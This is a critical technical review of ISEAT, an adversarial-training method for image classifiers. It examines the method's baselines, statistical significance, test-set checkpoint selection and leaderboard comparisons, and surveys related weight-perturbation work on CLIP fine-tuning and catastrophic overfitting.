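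The figure for plain adversarial training is identical to the one in the main CIFAR-10 results, including its standard deviation, so it seems to come from the original 200-epoch runs, not from a network that received the same 40 extra epochs. Fine-tuning also raised the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01 and picked the best checkpoint from 40 new candidates, and either change could have affected the baseline. The extra epochs alone might not have helped, since plain adversarial training tends to overfit.

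The missing control affects every gain measured from 53.42%, including the full method's 3.04 points, but not the 1.20-point difference between AWP and ISEAT, because both received the same fine-tuning.

The small standard deviations also need some caution. If all the fine-tuning runs began from one network, as the description suggests, their spread leaves out the variation between networks trained from scratch, which was 0.59 points for plain adversarial training. Sharing a starting network makes the comparison between methods cleaner, but gives less evidence about whether the same gain would appear from a different one.

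### Joint penalty against the alternatives

The next comparison sets the joint term against the two alternatives described earlier, all with squared logit distance:

| Penalty | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Input-only: ‖f(x+δ;θ) − f(x;θ)‖² | 85.49 ± 0.50 | 55.38 ± 0.32 |
| TRADES-AWP: ‖f(x+δ;θ+v) − f(x;θ+v)‖² | 85.52 ± 0.29 | 55.82 ± 0.46 |
| Joint: ‖f(x+δ;θ+v) − f(x;θ)‖² | 85.63 ± 0.13 | 56.46 ± 0.14 |

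Li and Spratling write that the joint term achieves "substantially higher accuracy and robustness" than the others, but the clean accuracies differ by at most 0.14 points, well within the variation between runs. The joint term's lead in robust accuracy over the input-only term is 1.08 points, about five times its standard error.

The 0.64-point lead over TRADES-AWP is less secure. It is about 2.3 times its standard error, and with three runs of each method, two equally good methods would differ by that ratio or more over one time in ten.

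The comparison may also favour the joint term in two ways. First, the joint term's result is identical to that of the rank-weighted version in the previous table, but the formulas for the three penalties contain no image weights, so the alternatives may have been unweighted. If they were, they should be compared with the joint term's unweighted result, 56.20%, which is only 0.38 points above TRADES-AWP. Second, the paper lists no separate λ for each penalty. At the same λ the joint term will often be the larger penalty, so a higher λ might have given TRADES-AWP some of the same benefit.

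### Two scores for the input-only term

The input-only term scores 54.50% in one comparison and 55.38% in the other, with clean accuracy of 84.10% and 85.49%. The paper does not explain the differences. The lower score is from the rank-weighted version, but weighting slightly improved the joint term, so it is unlikely to have lowered the input-only term's score by nearly a percentage point.

More likely, the 55.38% network also had AWP's weight shift in its cross-entropy loss. According to the caption, all three penalties smooth the input and weight loss landscapes jointly, which an input-only penalty without AWP would not do. If so, the three networks differ only in the penalty, as a fair comparison requires.

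If the 55.38% network was trained with AWP, the input-only term added just 0.12 points to AWP's 55.26%, compared with 0.56 for TRADES-AWP's comparison and 1.20 for the joint term. Nearly all the benefit would then come from including the weight shift in the penalty. If the network was trained without AWP, the 1.08-point gap between the input-only and joint terms also includes the benefit of shifting the weights in the cross-entropy, which AWP already provides.

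### Do the two parts reinforce each other?

Li and Spratling say that input smoothing and weight smoothing complement each other because their combined gain exceeds the sum of their separate gains. The input-only term gained 1.08 points and AWP alone gained 1.84, which add up to 2.92, while ISEAT, which combines both kinds of smoothing, gained 3.04.

The difference is 0.12 points, or 12 test images. It is calculated from four measured accuracies, whose errors combine to give it a standard error of about 0.37 points. The data fit a small reinforcing effect, no such effect, or some overlap between the parts equally well. The missing baseline also matters, because every point added to the accuracy of plain adversarial training would add a point to the difference.

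The choice of input-only score matters even more. If 55.38% were the right figure for the input-only term, the separate gains would add up to 3.80 points, and the combination's gain would be 0.76 points below that sum. The experiments do support the weaker claim that the combination is better than either part alone.

### Choosing checkpoints on the test set

After each epoch, Li and Spratling measured accuracy on the test images under ten-step PGD, and they kept the most accurate checkpoint. They then reported its AutoAttack results on the same images. This follows the practice of Rice and colleagues, but it makes the reported accuracy slightly too high, because the checkpoint was selected partly for doing well on those images by chance.

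The bias probably favours the baseline more than ISEAT, because plain adversarial training relies heavily on choosing the right checkpoint, whereas using the last checkpoint would barely change ISEAT's result.

Tuning could be a larger problem. The grid search covered λ and γ separately for each experimental setup, and the paper describes no validation set. If the search also used test images, ISEAT's figures include the benefit of picking the best of several values, which plain adversarial training doesn't get because it has neither parameter. Holding out a validation set from the training images would remove both concerns.

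The variation across three runs also reflects only the randomness in training. An accuracy near 56% would typically change by about half a point with a different sample of 10,000 test images. Differences between networks tested on the same images vary less, but a lead of a few tenths of a point is not enough to establish which method is better.

### Figures copied from other papers

Most of the results for competing methods in the main CIFAR-10 comparison come from other publications. Li and Spratling say those publications used the same network design and the same or very similar training settings. Small differences in settings can still affect the results more than the choice of method does.

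ISEAT's apparent lead over AWP shrinks by about half when both methods start from the same network and train on the same schedule. The main comparison uses AWP's published figure of 54.04%, which puts ISEAT 2.50 points ahead. In the fine-tuning experiments, where these are matched, AWP reached 55.26% and ISEAT led by 1.20 points.

The main comparison also leaves out AWP's strongest published version, which combines it with TRADES. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robustness to adversarial attacks, lists this version at 56.17% on the same network. It lists higher figures for two other rivals as well. The table gives robust accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets:

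| Method | Figure used by Li and Spratling | Figure on RobustBench | ISEAT's lead over the RobustBench figure (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 54.04 (85.57) | 56.17 (85.36) | 0.37 |
| LAS-AT, learned attack settings | 55.52 (87.74) | 56.26 (84.98) | 0.28 |
| FAT, friendly adversarial training | 47.48 (87.97) | 53.51 (84.52) | 3.03 |

The two sets of figures probably come from different variants of each method, since clean accuracy differs too. ISEAT still has the highest robust accuracy in the table, and its clean accuracy of 86.02% is higher than all three RobustBench entries'. But its leads over AWP and LAS-AT are about the size of its own standard deviation, and its lead over FAT is a third of the 9.06 points that the paper cites when it calls FAT's strategy defective.

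Comparisons on smaller networks are equally fragile. On an 18-layer network, ISEAT reaches 51.76%, compared with 51.20% for SGLR-AT, a 2024 method that softens the training labels. For TRADES with AWP on networks of the same depth, Yang and colleagues report 49.56%, while Jin and colleagues report 51.7%. These two results for the same method differ by over two points, nearly four times ISEAT's lead over SGLR-AT.

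The baseline seems sound. Li and Spratling obtained 53.42% for plain adversarial training on WideResNet-34-10, slightly above the 52.60% that Wu and colleagues obtained, so ISEAT's gain is not exaggerated by an unusually low baseline.

### A rival logit penalty without weight shifts

*Boosting Adversarial Training via Fisher-Rao Norm-based Regularization* (Yin and Ruan, 2024) adds a penalty on the logits and an adaptive form of adversarial logit pairing to existing methods, but does not perturb the weights. Combined with MART, this method reached 59.10% accuracy on WideResNet-34-10, compared with 60.95% for ISEAT, with both measured under PGD-20 instead of AutoAttack.

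PGD-20 is a poor basis for this ranking because it overstates the robustness of some methods, including MART, more than others. Robust Weight Perturbation, for example, scores higher than ISEAT under PGD-20 but lower under AutoAttack.

Yin and Ruan support ISEAT's practice of changing the penalty during training. They measured the gap between the true class's logit and the logit farthest from it, and compared the average gap on correctly classified and misclassified training images. The relative difference between the two averages correlated positively with the extra test loss caused by adversarial training in early epochs, and negatively in late ones. They therefore regularise only at the beginning and end of training, and differently in each stage. ISEAT applies its penalty only in the second half of training on most datasets.

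### No attack designed for ISEAT

Li and Spratling report no attack tailored to their method. AutoAttack uses the same procedure on every network, so it may miss weaknesses that a researcher who knows how a defence works could find. A tailored attack on a network trained to have stable logits might use many more random starts, or test whether perturbations that fool an AWP network also fool the ISEAT one.

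RobustBench records how much stronger attacks have lowered AutoAttack's figures for other defences:

| Type of network | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained PreAct ResNet-18 | 58.63 | 58.50 |
| Adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 | 62.80 | 62.76 |
| WideResNet with added operations that make its features sparse | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| WideResNet with a block based on differential equations | 71.28 | 64.20 |
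| DenseNet that keeps only its largest activations | 18.50 | 7.40 |

The large drops occur in networks with unusual components. A network trained with ISEAT has none, because the weight shift and the penalty are used only during training, so it belongs with the first two rows. A large hidden weakness is therefore unlikely but still possible, because PGD overestimated the robustness of networks trained with logit squeezing, which have no unusual components either.

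The drop in accuracy between attacks also suggests that ISEAT's robustness does not come mainly from masking gradients, which should cause a larger drop. ISEAT loses about 4.4 points from PGD-20 to AutoAttack. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, plain adversarial training lost 3.5 points, TRADES 3.3 and MART 7.5.

### Current standing

In a 2023 preprint, Li and Spratling claimed a record 61.55% robust accuracy with extra images. As of April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy, but it is much larger and its training used 300 million synthetic images.

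Model size explains only part of the difference. ISEAT reached 61.55% with WideResNet-28-10, and the same architecture now reaches 67.73% with 20 million synthetic images. That six-point gain is about five times what the joint term added to AWP.

ISEAT compares better among networks trained without extra or synthetic images. Five such WideResNet-34-10 entries on RobustBench have higher robust accuracy (56.94% to 58.04%) than basic ISEAT (56.54%). With IDBH, ISEAT reaches 59.32%, which would exceed every such entry, including those with larger networks. However, RobustBench does not list ISEAT, so this ranking relies on Li and Spratling's own measurements, and the leaderboard's newest entries date from 2024.

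The top CIFAR-100 entry on RobustBench reaches 42.66% robust accuracy, using a large network and 50 million synthetic images. ISEAT reaches 28.17% with an 18-layer network and no synthetic images. Two comparable entries have slightly lower robust accuracy than ISEAT (27.67% and 27.14%) but higher clean accuracy (65.45% and 62.02%, compared with ISEAT's 53.19%). Most users would probably prefer either of them, since they gain nine to twelve points of clean accuracy and lose at most about one point of robust accuracy.

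All of ISEAT's results are for convolutional networks on small images, under attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel value. Li and Spratling report no results for attacks with a limit on the Euclidean length of the overall change, where AWP had mixed results on robust overfitting.

### Fine-tuning vision-language models

Researchers have since used weight shifts in other kinds of training. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) fine-tune CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text. Their method, GRACE, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. It applies harmful shifts in the same restricted form as these matrices, and allows more complex shifts in layers where the loss curves more sharply.

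GRACE also compares three embeddings of each image, which are the vectors CLIP uses to represent it: one from the clean image, one from the attacked image and one from the model with shifted weights. It penalises the volume these vectors span, which is small when they point in similar directions. On its own, this penalty is a looser requirement than logit stability, because the volume is zero whenever two of the vectors coincide, wherever the third lies.

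Chopra and colleagues report that GRACE raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images by 10.8% and accuracy under attack by 13.5%. Accuracy on images from other sources was 57.0%, close to the original model's 57.4%. They attribute the improvement to the combination of flatter minima and more stable embeddings.

GRACE is similar to ISEAT in that both limit how far harmful shifts in the input and the weights move a model's output. But GRACE compares embeddings instead of logits, and treats the attacked image and the shifted weights as separate cases. Its results therefore support combining weight shifts with stable outputs, but it does not test the joint term.

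### Single-step training and faulty weights

Adversarial training with a one-step attack is much faster than with PGD, but it can suddenly fail. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, the network learns to resist the one-step attack but loses nearly all its robustness to attacks with more steps. *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (Lin, 2024) traces the failure to "pseudo-robust shortcuts" in the network and counters it with weight perturbations that vary from layer to layer. It reports that this prevents the collapse and further improves robustness.

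That result supports weight shifts but does not test a penalty on the logits. ISEAT could in principle run with a one-step attack, because its measure of vulnerability needs only the loss before and after the attack. Li and Spratling point out that GAIRAT would need a separate multi-step attack. Their own experiments all use ten steps.

A weight shift most resembles the real threat when that threat is a fault in stored weights. Tsai and colleagues attacked images and weights jointly, but in training they penalised a theoretical bound instead of the distance between two sets of logits. A network trained with the joint term might tolerate small faults better than an ordinary one. But its training covers only one shift per batch and limits that shift to less than 1% of each layer's weights, whereas a single flipped bit can change one stored weight by orders of magnitude.
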